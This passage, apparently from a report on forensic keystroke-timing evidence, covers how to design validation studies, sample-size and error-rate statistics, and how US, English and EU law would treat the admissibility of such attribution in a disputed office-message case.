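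The two positions are compatible if the laboratory reports likelihood ratios and tests them on known samples, as the voice-comparison consensus recommends. The practitioner must still judge whether the test data resemble the case closely enough. Morrison and colleagues want the practitioner to tell the court that this judgement is subjective and explain the reasons for it. Morrison points out that the practitioner makes the judgement before analysing the samples, and so cannot know which side it will favour.

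For keystrokes, PCAST's demand for tests matters more than its choice of measure. Fingerprint examiners have long experience to draw on, even if it is hard to check. Hardly anyone has experience of attributing short office messages by keystroke timing, so there is little informed judgement to rely on. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), some voice practitioners dispute that there is only one acceptable way to show validity, and favour testing the human expert's competence. That is reasonable when a person makes the comparison, but when software produces the score, testing the expert does not measure the software's error rates.

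### A study designed for a disputed message

A laboratory that wanted to handle cases like the front-desk dispute could recruit 900 office workers, in groups who share a workplace. It would use 300 of them to train and calibrate the system and the other 600 to test it. Everyone from the same office should be in the same set. Otherwise the network might learn the quirks of a keyboard in training and recognise them in the test.

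Each of the 600 participants would write a complaint in their own words on a shared office computer. Seven weeks later, they would give reference samples on that computer and on an unfamiliar laptop. The laboratory would also save some of their ordinary typing from the week of the complaint. It could then measure how much accuracy depends on which reference samples it uses, and repeat the comparison using only the first 50, 100 and 300 keystrokes of each complaint.

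The impostors should be colleagues who used the same computer, so that differences between machines can't help the system to tell them apart.

The laboratory should report forgery trials separately from trials with ordinary impostors, because a combined false match rate would depend on how many forgeries it included. For the forgery trials, some colleagues would practise a target's typing rhythm with software that shows them their mistakes, and a program would generate timings from the target's own recordings.

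An outside organisation should hold the answers and send the examiner coded files. In some sets, none of the candidates should be the typist. PCAST reports that firearms studies in which the right answer was always among the options underestimated false match and inconclusive rates by more than a hundredfold. Ideally, the test files would be disguised as ordinary cases, because people work differently when they know they are being tested. A laboratory with only a few typing cases a year would find that hard to arrange.

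The test should cover the whole process, including the people who handle the files. If the software alone has a false-match rate of 0.1%, and mislabelled files cause false matches in another 0.2% of comparisons, the overall rate is about 0.3%.

Before the test starts, the laboratory should publish the software version, the data-cleaning rules, the threshold and the pass marks. For example, it might require an upper limit of 1% on the false match rate, a false non-match rate below 30% for 300-keystroke messages, and a Cllr below 1. People can reasonably disagree about these figures, but they should raise their objections before anyone sees the results.

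The plan also needs a rule for handling inconclusive samples. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its false match rate is 1% of all tests, but every conclusion it reached was wrong. A keystroke laboratory could understate its error rate in the same way by setting aside short or irregular messages, so it should calculate error rates from the conclusive results and report how many samples it set aside.

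### How many comparisons are enough

A test with no false matches does not show that the false match rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

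*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The previous edition of the biometric standard, ISO/IEC (2006), includes the "rule of 3", under which a laboratory needs about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false matches to show that the false match rate (FMR) is no higher than 0.1%. This bound also limits the likelihood ratio an expert can claim for a match to 1/FMR.

| Independent comparisons, none falsely matched | Upper 95% bound on FMR | Highest LR for a match at that bound |
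|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An expert who has tested 100 independent pairs without a false match cannot justify an LR of 558, even if the software reports one. Morrison and colleagues recommend a similar check. They would suspect a mistake if a system reported an LR of 10,000 in a case after its LRs in validation had ranged from 1/1,000 to 100.

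Three thousand comparisons is the minimum, and a good system could easily fail a test of that size, because one false match raises the upper bound on the false match rate to about 0.16%. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would make three false matches on average and have only a 5% chance of making none. Even at half that rate, the chance of making none would be only 22%. To give a system with a true rate of 0.05% a 79% chance of passing, the laboratory would need about 20,000 independent comparisons and could allow up to 12 false matches.

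### Why repeated comparisons of the same people do not count

Testing 30 innocent people 100 times each against the bookkeeper's references gives 3,000 comparisons, but it is a weaker test than comparing 3,000 different people once each. Suppose one person in 20 types so much like her that they match half the time, and nobody else ever matches. The true false match rate is then 2.5%. But there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 is one of those people, in which case the test finds no false matches. The laboratory would then claim an upper limit of 0.1% when the true rate was 25 times as high. With 3,000 different people, finding no false matches would be practically impossible.

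After the first few comparisons, each person mostly repeats what the laboratory already knows about them. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of comparisons per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). In this example ρ is about 0.49, so the 3,000 comparisons give about as much information as 61 independent ones.

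This problem affects careful papers too. For their voice test, Ahmed and Imtiaz drew 1,000,000 different-speaker pairs of recordings from only 40 speakers. Those speakers form just 780 pairs, so each pair of speakers supplied nearly 1,300 comparisons on average. Ahmed and Imtiaz estimated uncertainty by resampling the pairs of recordings, which treats the comparisons as independent and probably makes the margins of error too narrow. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* handles this better by resampling the participants. However, if a test found no false matches, resampling cannot estimate the uncertainty in the false-match rate, because every resample will also contain none.

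The safest design uses each person in only one different-person comparison. The 600 office workers would then give 300 pairs, enough for an upper bound of 1%. Comparing everyone with everyone else would produce 179,700 pairs and a better estimate of the average error rate, but the estimate would be far less precise than that number suggests. The laboratory can reuse the same 600 people for different message lengths or keyboards if it reports a separate error rate for each condition and doesn't pool the comparisons.

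Showing that the false match rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 6,000 people, at two per comparison. The online competition's desktop test had enough people, at 15,000, but they typed under the wrong conditions. A laboratory is unlikely to recruit thousands of office workers for a single dispute. A validation done for one case will more often support an upper bound of 1% to 3%, which limits the likelihood ratio for a match to between 34 and 100.

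### How the existing studies measure up

The next table compares two studies of typist identification, which Shadman and colleagues list under forensic investigation, with two stronger tests that were not designed for a particular case. The first two columns are based on Shadman and colleagues' account, and "not stated" means that they do not mention the point.

| Requirement | Mohlala, Ikuesan and Venter | Mondal and Bours | Online competition | *Template Ageing* |
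|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects absent from training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Samples from different days | Not stated | Probably, across exams | No | Yes |
| Samples from different devices | Not stated | Not stated | No | Some, after a lockdown |
| Text like a disputed message | No, one password | Partly, exam answers | Partly, copied sentences | No, passwords |
| Impostors from a relevant population | No | Only for a dispute among students | No | No |
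| False match rate at a set threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Forgery trials | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |

Mohlala, Ikuesan and Venter come closest to presenting their method as ready for investigators, but their study meets the fewest requirements. Their features included finger pressure and fingertip area, which a touchscreen can measure but an ordinary keyboard cannot, so the front-desk computer would have recorded neither. Shadman and colleagues report that the method first attributed one user's pattern to the wrong person, and that a further attribution step then identified all 42 users correctly. They take this as evidence of reliable attribution in digital forensics. But even if the 42 people count as 42 independent tests without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 7%, and that figure applies only to people typing a familiar password on a touchscreen.

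Mondal and Bours used more realistic text, from 64 students who each typed at least 500 keystrokes in each of three online exams. The recordings seem to be the ones from the one-handed typing competition, which also had 64 students and three exams. The system learned from part of the first exam. Its best accuracy was 89.7%, so about one attribution in ten was wrong. All the typists were in the pool, so the study did not test whether the system could recognise an outsider. The study is relevant evidence for a university investigating who sat an exam, but much weaker evidence about who typed a short message in an office.

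The competition provides the best support for a precise false match rate, but it does not fully meet PCAST's criterion of independence because Stragapede co-wrote both the competition paper and the Type2Branch paper. This overlap is a reason to want a second large test from a separate group, although it is not evidence that anyone favoured the system, and the code is public, so others can check.

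By PCAST's criteria, the foundational validity of keystroke comparison has not been established for attributing short, freely written messages. Firearms analysis fell short of those criteria with only one appropriately designed study. None of these four studies combines message-like text, a realistic gap in time and impostors who shared the keyboard, and none reports a forgery trial.

### Keeping the version that passed

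A validation result applies only to the system tested. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of one version of open-code voice software on data already used to assess several other systems. Keystroke laboratories could likewise test their systems on a shared collection of realistic messages.

A system that has been retrained, even on the same data, is a new system and needs a new validation. The same applies after a change to the cleaning rules, the threshold or the calibration data. After a small change, such as a new report layout, the laboratory can rerun the old test files and confirm that every score is identical. If any score has changed, the system needs a new validation.

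That validation also needs fresh test subjects. Suppose a developer retrains a network 20 times and tests each version on the same 300 independent pairs. If every version has an actual false match rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of making no false matches. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one version made none. Versions of the same network tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but quoting only the best version's result would still be misleading. An outside organisation could prevent this by keeping some samples back for a final test.

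The laboratory's records should let another expert rebuild the comparison years later, for example in an appeal. They should include:

- a copy of the code, the trained network and the software libraries it depends on, with a hash of each
- a coded list of the people whose typing the laboratory used for training, calibration and validation, so that others can check for overlap
- the cleaning rules, threshold and calibration settings
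- any random values that affected the score, such as the synthetic timings in Type2Branch
- the date of and reason for each change, and the test that followed it

The defence needs the records of the analysis as well as a description of it. PCAST wants other scientists to be able to review the procedures, results and laboratory notes from the case. Morrison and colleagues add that a second practitioner cannot judge whether the validation data suit the case unless those data are clearly described.

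An expert who reads the code can find a wrong formula or a bad cleaning rule, but can learn little about how a neural network will behave. The bookkeeper's expert should therefore be able to run the exact version that produced the score. The expert could then test whether the four colleagues' typing also matches the bookkeeper's references, or whether the result changes when a few doubtful keystrokes are removed.

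Privacy complicates access to the data because a keystroke log contains everything a person typed, possibly including passwords. A laboratory running its own study can avoid most of the problem by asking participants to write invented messages and to consent in advance to inspection of their logs. An expert examining logs from a real office may have to work under supervision on the laboratory's premises.

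Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. If a vendor tests its own product and forbids anyone else to run it, the only evidence for the error rate comes from a company that profits from a low figure. A laboratory should secure the right to share the system with opposing experts before it buys a licence, because it will have little bargaining power once it has used the software in a case.

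## How courts decide whether to admit it

No court appears to have published a ruling on whether keystroke timing can help prove who typed a message. A judge may still have faced the question, because trial judges often rule without publishing an opinion and many cases settle before a ruling.

The case that sounds closest concerns text messages. *Who Was Texting During the Alleged Kidnapping and Rape?* (Chaski, 2020) describes a woman who accused her estranged husband of holding her captive and raping her, both of which he denied. Someone sent 24 texts from her phone during the three hours at issue. She said he had taken the phone and was writing to her family so that they would not worry. The defence argued that she had the phone and could have texted for help.

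Chaski built a statistical model of each spouse's sentence structure from more than 3,000 earlier texts. The model was 96% accurate on texts of known authorship, and it attributed 23 of the 24 disputed texts to the wife. A second method, which Chaski calls keyboard dynamics, examined typing habits, in particular whether a text began with a space. The wife tended to begin her texts with a space, and most of the disputed texts began with one too.

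Despite its name, this second method needs no timing data or key log, because an opening space remains in the delivered message. It may share a weakness with timing evidence, though. If the wife's earlier texts came from her phone and the husband's from his, a quirk of her phone's software would point to her no matter who was holding it. The prosecutor dropped the kidnapping and rape charges, but the husband was convicted of other crimes because he admitted hitting her. Chaski reports no ruling on whether either method was admissible.

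A judge asked to admit the front-desk comparison would therefore have to work from general rules and from rulings on other kinds of evidence.

### What Rule 702 requires

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the judge must find it more likely than not that each requirement is met. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight the jury should give the testimony.

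Before the change, a judge might have treated a seven-week gap between the accusation and the reference samples as a matter for cross-examination. Now the judge has to decide whether keystroke attribution is reliable across such a gap before the jury hears the evidence.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony, not to the identity of the typist. Weak evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 2.9, may therefore well be admissible if good tests support it, while a seemingly much stronger ratio of 558 should be excluded if it rests on tests that don't resemble the case. If the court admits the evidence, the jury then decides how much weight to give it.

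The official note to the 2023 amendment also advises that judges should receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and could be wrong.

### The Daubert factors

Federal courts and many state courts judge reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Selznick lists five in *Forensic Linguistics*. The table applies them to the front-desk message.

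| Factor | For admission | Against admission |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on thousands of people, with public code | Not on short messages by people who share a keyboard |
| Peer review and publication | Decades of papers | Most are about logins |
| Error rate | Measured at stated thresholds | Equal error rates run from 3.3% to 25.5%, depending on the test |
| Standards | An international standard for testing biometrics | No agreed minimum length of text or form of report |
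| Acceptance by scientists | Accepted as a biometric for logins | Little sign of acceptance for disputed messages |

Almost all the entries in the middle column concern keystroke comparison in general, while almost all those on the right concern this use of it. Which column matters more depends on how broadly the judge frames the question. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony. Risinger, writing in the *Albany Law Review*, reads the decision as also requiring judges to assess reliability for the particular "task at hand" rather than for a field on average. On that reading, the competition results are only a starting point, because the task here is to attribute three lines of angry prose to one of five people.

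Federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware consider further factors, including the method's relationship to established techniques and its uses outside court. Keystroke timing does better on outside use than many forensic methods because companies rely on it for security. But login systems combine it with other safeguards, so their use of it gives little support for relying on it to accuse someone.

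### What happened to voice comparison

Courts have faced the same question with voice comparison. From the 1970s to the 1990s, experts compared spectrograms, pictures of the sound in a recording. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a count of published rulings between 1967 and 1999, in which 22 admitted voice testimony and 15 excluded it. Scientists had criticised the method almost from the start. The FBI stopped using it in court after a critical National Research Council report in 1979, but kept using it in investigations until 2011.

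The turning point in court was *United States v. Angleton* (2003), in which the defence offered voice spectrogram evidence. After a long hearing, the judge excluded it because scientists had not widely accepted the technique and its error rates were "unknown and vary widely depending on the conditions" of the analysis. Morrison and Thompson found no later reported case in which such evidence survived a *Daubert* challenge.

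Researchers have measured error rates for keystroke attribution, but the rates vary widely with conditions, so the second half of the judge's complaint applies here. An expert can answer it only with a rate measured under conditions like those of the case. Under the ruling, a defence lawyer who wants to use a non-match to clear the bookkeeper faces the same test.

Newer voice systems compare recordings automatically and resemble keystroke software more closely. In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism case in New York, prosecutors offered an expert who had used one of these systems alongside older methods. The judge held an extensive hearing, but the case ended in a plea before any ruling, so it is not authority for admitting or excluding automated comparisons. Morrison and Thompson expected such evidence to return to court soon and thought its complexity would make it hard for judges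 to assess.

Some judges have excluded voice experts for a different reason. In a 2013 case in Puerto Rico, the court thought jurors could listen to the recordings and decide for themselves. Morrison and Thompson think that confidence is misplaced. The argument would fail for keystrokes anyway, because no juror can hear or see a 30-millisecond difference in how long a key is held. Jurors need an expert for this evidence, but they would also have difficulty noticing when the expert is wrong.

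### How far the expert may go

A court can admit part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest. In *United States v. Van Wyk*, Bassler (2000) had to decide how much an FBI agent could tell a New Jersey jury about threatening letters. The agent, James Fitzgerald, had compared their spelling, punctuation and phrasing with those of letters the defendant was known to have written, and concluded that the defendant wrote all the threatening letters. The government conceded that the field was novel.

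Bassler found no known error rate, no recognised standard, no meaningful peer review and no agreement on how much writing an expert needs. Two other law enforcement officers had checked the agent's results, but nobody outside the FBI had. Bassler still found the agent qualified, and treated the gaps in his training as a matter of weight. The ruling divided his testimony into three parts:

- He could point out similarities between the letters and say how common each one was in his experience.
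- He could not say who wrote the disputed letters, because jurors might give an FBI expert's conclusion more weight than the method deserved.
- He could not rely on the defendant's history or on the women who received the letters.

Bassler imposed the last restriction because the agent had in effect assumed that Van Wyk was the aggressor and inferred from this that he was the author, when the jury had to decide whether he was the aggressor based on whether he was the author. The same problem would arise if a keystroke examiner learned that the bookkeeper had a grudge against the manager and let that influence a borderline score.

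The compromise came from handwriting cases. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), a Massachusetts judge let an expert describe similarities with a robbery note but not name the writer. Other judges have admitted more. In *United States v. Prime* (2002), Judge Lasnik admitted a Secret Service examiner's opinion that the defendant's handwriting was on counterfeit money orders. In *United States v. Zajac* (2010), Judge Waddoups heard four days of evidence about another authorship analysis by Fitzgerald and again excluded only part of it. According to Chaski, US courts have admitted, partly admitted and excluded authorship evidence. Selznick finds that their decisions are inconsistent, and that whether a court applies the *Daubert* factors at all has not depended on the type of linguistic method.

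A judge who applied the *Van Wyk* compromise mechanically to keystrokes would exclude the error rates and the likelihood ratio, which are the useful part of this evidence, and leave jurors with a list of similarities, the part most likely to mislead them on its own. Jurors can compare two misspellings for themselves. But if an examiner tells them only that the bookkeeper holds "s" for an average of 98 milliseconds and the questioned hold was 90, they can't tell whether half the office would be as close. The FBI agent in *Van Wyk* could at least draw on years of reading threatening letters to say which habits were rare. Hardly any keystroke examiner has comparable experience.

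The ban on naming the author carries over to keystroke evidence. An examiner could give the likelihood ratio and describe the tests behind it, but could not offer an opinion that the bookkeeper typed the message, because that opinion depends on evidence outside the examiner's expertise.

### States that use the Frye test

Some states, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a novel scientific method to have gained general acceptance in its field. In these states, general acceptance, the last row of the table, can decide whether the evidence is admitted.

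The argument is then about what counts as the field and what it accepts. Biometrics researchers generally agree that typing rhythm carries information about identity, and the evidence might pass if that is enough. A judge who asks whether forensic scientists accept the attribution of short, freely written messages should find that they don't, since almost nobody is doing it. The second question is better, because the first would let in any use of typing rhythm, however little text there was.

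Massachusetts, where the *Purdy* case on disputed e-mails was decided, combines the two tests. A party there can rely on general acceptance or show reliability in other ways, so a court could admit testimony from a keystroke expert with good validation data before the wider field accepts the method.

### When nobody testifies as an expert

Furman writes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers the output of artificial intelligence (AI) directly or through a witness who can run the program but doesn't know how it works. A party might therefore avoid the test for experts by not calling one. For example, the employer might have its office manager run the log through a commercial program and bring the printout, "match: bookkeeper", to court.

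Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Under the draft that the committee revised in May 2026, AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The offering party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

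The draft note that accompanies the rule lists what a judge would usually consider. Several items are directly relevant to keystroke software:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system

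According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and producing validation studies with a low error rate. A deep network like Type2Branch would need this kind of expert support, and no such validation studies exist yet for messages like the accusation.

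The proposed rule may not clearly cover simpler programs. The version published for comment in 2025 applied to "machine-generated" evidence, which many commenters thought too broad. The revised draft applies to AI, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Software that reports a match probably qualifies, even if it uses only the scaled Manhattan distance. A spreadsheet that shows the distance and leaves the conclusion to the reader may not, although an untrained witness could misuse either.

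Rule 707 was still a draft in December 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Opinion was divided. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

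In May 2026 the committee decided to study proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 further instead of publishing the new draft. Its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all, and LCJ wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to influence that discussion. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if it goes ahead, the rule could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

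Until then, opposing counsel can argue that the printout is in effect expert opinion and that Rule 702 applies anyway. Counsel can also seek to exclude it under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A bare "match" from a program that no witness can explain is a good candidate for exclusion under that rule.

### Disputes about the log itself

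Both the key log and the comparison have to be admitted, but the standard for the log is lower. A party generally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims it is. A technician's certificate can sometimes provide that evidence without live testimony. But the certificate would show only that the file came from the front-desk recorder, not that the times are accurate enough for the comparison or that the comparison method works.

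A defendant who claims that somebody forged the keystroke log can expect the judge to ask for evidence from her own case. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. A judge could exclude a demonstration of a program that imitates typing for the same reason.

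The rules committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party alleging fabrication by generative AI would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Furman reports that few courts have dealt with deepfakes and that only fifteen judges in a survey had encountered the issue. The draft would cover keystroke times fabricated by a generative neural network but probably not a replayed recording or a hand-edited log, though these would do the bookkeeper the same harm.

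### England and Wales

English criminal courts admit expert evidence if it is relevant, the jury needs it, the expert is competent and the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. The Criminal Procedure Rules require the expert's report to contain the information the court needs to judge that reliability. The Criminal Practice Directions tell judges to consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method and whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty. They also warn against opinions based on unjustified assumptions or insufficiently tested hypotheses. An opinion that assumes error rates from online volunteers apply to an office dispute would be open to both objections.

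A keystroke expert who reports a likelihood ratio would face a further difficulty. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction in a case where an expert had used a likelihood-ratio formula to evaluate a shoe mark. The court objected to such formulas outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. Many forensic scientists criticised the decision, but a defence lawyer could cite it against a keystroke ratio based on competition data. The expert would need to show that the data provide the firm statistical base the court required. Replacing the number with a phrase such as "moderate support" would not solve the problem, because the phrase would rest on the same data.

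The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code came into force in October 2023. Courts may take a breach of it into account, so a laboratory should find out whether its work falls within the code before it accepts a case.

English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to prove that the computer was working. Parliament's repeal of that section shifted the burden in practice to the person challenging the record. The Post Office scandal showed the danger of this, because prosecutors relied on accounting software called Horizon to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters over money that was often not missing, and the defendants had little means of finding the software's faults. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence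 on reforming the presumption in January 2025, so lawyers will need to check whether the law has changed before they rely on the presumption or plan to rebut it.

For keystrokes, the presumption should extend only to the recorder. It might support an assumption that the front-desk computer logged times as designed, but not the claim that the comparison identifies people, because a computer that works properly can still run a method that doesn't. To rebut the presumption, the bookkeeper's expert could point to key presses without releases, or to times that advance in coarse steps. The expert needs the raw log to find either, so a court should order its disclosure before applying the presumption.

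Civil courts apply a simpler test. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, parties need the court's permission to use an expert, and the court restricts expert evidence to what is reasonably needed to resolve the case. A judge might refuse permission for a costly keystroke study if door records could settle the dispute.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the AI systems that investigators use and leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for law enforcement authorities to use in evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. Its recitals list keystroke characteristics among the features that biometric identification can use.

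It is debatable whether attributing a message to a suspect counts as evaluating the reliability of evidence. A prosecutor could say that the comparison creates new evidence. The defence could answer that it tests the claim that the suspect wrote the message. A police force that bought keystroke software would be wise to assume that the stricter duties apply. These duties include representative data, automatic logs, human oversight and a stated level of accuracy. A developer who met them would have produced much of the information a court needs to assess the software's reliability.

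Under the Act as passed, these high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. Anyone relying on the duties in a case should check the amended text for the date that applies. A breach would not automatically make the evidence inadmissible, but a defence lawyer could use it to challenge the evidence.

### The arguments for and against admission

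A lawyer seeking to admit the front-desk comparison can fairly say that judges have let juries hear weaker methods. The FBI agent in *Van Wyk* had no error rate, whereas keystroke systems have error rates at stated thresholds, and the opposing side can run their code. Jurors cannot assess typing rhythm without help. If the judge excludes the comparison, jurors may rely more on the account name, which does not identify the typist. The expert would give the likelihood ratio and its uncertainty and describe the tests, without naming the bookkeeper as the typist. Cross-examination could expose the remaining weaknesses.

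Opponents of admission can argue that courts admitted handwriting and authorship evidence before Rule 702 stated the standard so plainly, and that a bad precedent for one method is a poor reason to admit another. No published study has tested a keystroke system under conditions like those at the front desk, so the expert has error rates only for a different task. Cross-examination is a weak remedy because the expert can't explain why a deep network placed two samples close together. Jurors may also fall into the prosecutor's fallacy, even after a careful explanation.

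On current evidence, the case for excluding a keystroke comparison is stronger when a prosecutor offers it to show that a particular person typed a short message. If the method's error rate is missing, an expert's promise to testify cautiously doesn't make up for it.

Different facts could reverse that conclusion. Suppose the questioned message runs to 600 keystrokes, all typed by hand, and the same recorder captured the five employees' ordinary work that week. The laboratory has tested the exact version of its software on similar messages from people who shared computers, and the bookkeeper's expert has run the software. A judge would then have good reason to admit the comparison with the limits described above. If the message instead has 60 keystrokes, the reference samples were taken seven weeks later on a police laptop, and the vendor refuses access, the judge should exclude it. Most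 disputes will fall between these two cases, and the error rate under similar conditions should then matter most because it already reflects the effects of length, delay and equipment.

### Criminal trials, civil claims and workplace hearings

Rule 702 is the same in federal civil and criminal cases, but the consequences of admitting weak evidence differ. If each of the five people was equally likely to have typed the message and a judge admits a match with a likelihood ratio of 2.9, the probability that the bookkeeper typed it rises from 20% to about 42%. The cleaner's report that the bookkeeper was at the desk, which has a likelihood ratio of 5, raises it to about 78%. That would satisfy the civil standard, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not, but it should leave a criminal jury with a reasonable doubt.

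Criminal defendants in the United States also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not present an absent analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree over whether an expert may still rely on such statements without disclosing them, and that most seem not to allow it. If one analyst decides which keystrokes to discard and another testifies about the score, the defence may object that it cannot question the person who discarded the data. To avoid this objection, the prosecution should call the analyst who did the work.

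Workplace hearings usually don't screen expert evidence this way. *Van Wyk* mentions a 1994 decision in which California's State Personnel Board accepted a stylistics expert's evidence that an employee had written anonymous letters. In 2000, Bassler did not let an expert in the same field tell a criminal jury who the author was. In *United States v. Clifford*, in 1983, the government did not offer its linguistic expert, acknowledging that such analysis was then only an investigative tool.

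In England, employment tribunals are not bound by the courts' rules on admissibility. In a misconduct dismissal, a tribunal generally asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. It does not decide afresh whether the employee typed the message. A manager impressed by a vendor's "match" might therefore dismiss the bookkeeper on evidence that a criminal judge would exclude. She would do best to challenge the investigation, by asking whether the employer requested the error rate, compared the other four people's typing and gave her expert the log.

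## How investigators should use and report it

An employer or detective usually acts on a keystroke comparison long before a judge or tribunal sees it. A score that justifies asking someone where she was that evening may not justify accusing her.

### Finding leads and supporting an accusation

An investigator with many possible typists may use the comparison to decide whom to check first. A false non-match is then the more serious error, because the investigator may stop looking at the person who typed the message. Suppose 50 people could have used the front-desk computer. At the loosest threshold in the large desktop test, a search would keep about five innocent people and drop the true typist once in 200 cases. The search saves a lot of work if door records can clear those five in an afternoon.

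A false match is the most important error in an accusation. On the typing evidence alone, each person on that shortlist has about a 17% chance of being the typist, so an employer who dismissed one of them for "matching" would probably dismiss an innocent person.

The shortlist's reliability also depends on how closely the case resembles the test conditions. At the error rates for passwords typed seven weeks apart, the search would miss the true typist a quarter of the time. It is therefore safer to use the scores to decide whom to investigate first than to clear anyone. Being treated as a lead can also harm a person, for example through a suspension or a search of private messages, so the investigator should start with the least intrusive check that could clear them.

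Amazon's detection of a North Korean worker is a good example of a lead, although it did not involve personal typing rhythm. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, described the case to Bloomberg for *Amazon caught North Korean IT worker tracing keystroke data* (2025). According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, a staffing agency had supplied an administrator who was supposedly in Arizona, where Amazon had sent a laptop. Security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers, when a few dozen is normal.

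A steady delay leaves typing rhythm unchanged. If two key presses are 140 milliseconds apart and both arrive 110 milliseconds late, they still arrive 140 milliseconds apart. The lag suggested that the typist was far from Arizona, but a slow connection could also have caused it. Amazon therefore watched the account for several days. It found that someone was controlling the laptop remotely and traced the connection to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Detects North Korean Worker Disguised as Partner Employee*.

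Schmidt also said that Amazon would not have found the worker if it had not been looking for North Koreans (Underhill, 2025, *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*). The press accounts give no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest employees with slow connections set off the same alarm. This omission would be serious if Amazon had relied on the lag alone.

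### A working sequence

A case manager who knows the allegation should gather the evidence, and a separate examiner should receive coded files and compare them. A small employer will probably need an outside laboratory for the comparison.

1. **Preserve the records.** The case manager secures the raw key log before anyone analyses it, along with door and camera records, which many systems soon overwrite.
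2. **Write down the competing explanations.** The bookkeeper may have typed the message, or a colleague, a visitor or a program may have produced it. The case manager notes what evidence would count for or against each explanation.
3. **List the people who could have reached the keyboard.** The list should rest on evidence other than typing and give a reason for leaving anyone out.
4. **Choose reference samples by a rule.** For example, the case manager might take the first 1,000 keystrokes that each of the five people typed at the front desk on each of the five previous working days. The same rule applies to everyone, and nobody has seen a score yet.
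5. **Compare blind.** The examiner fixes the software version and threshold, then compares the message with every set of references without knowing which set is the suspect's.
6. **Repeat the comparison with other reasonable choices.** The examiner reports all the results, including those that weaken the first one.
7. **Look for independent evidence of presence.** The case manager reveals the names only after the examiner has signed the results.

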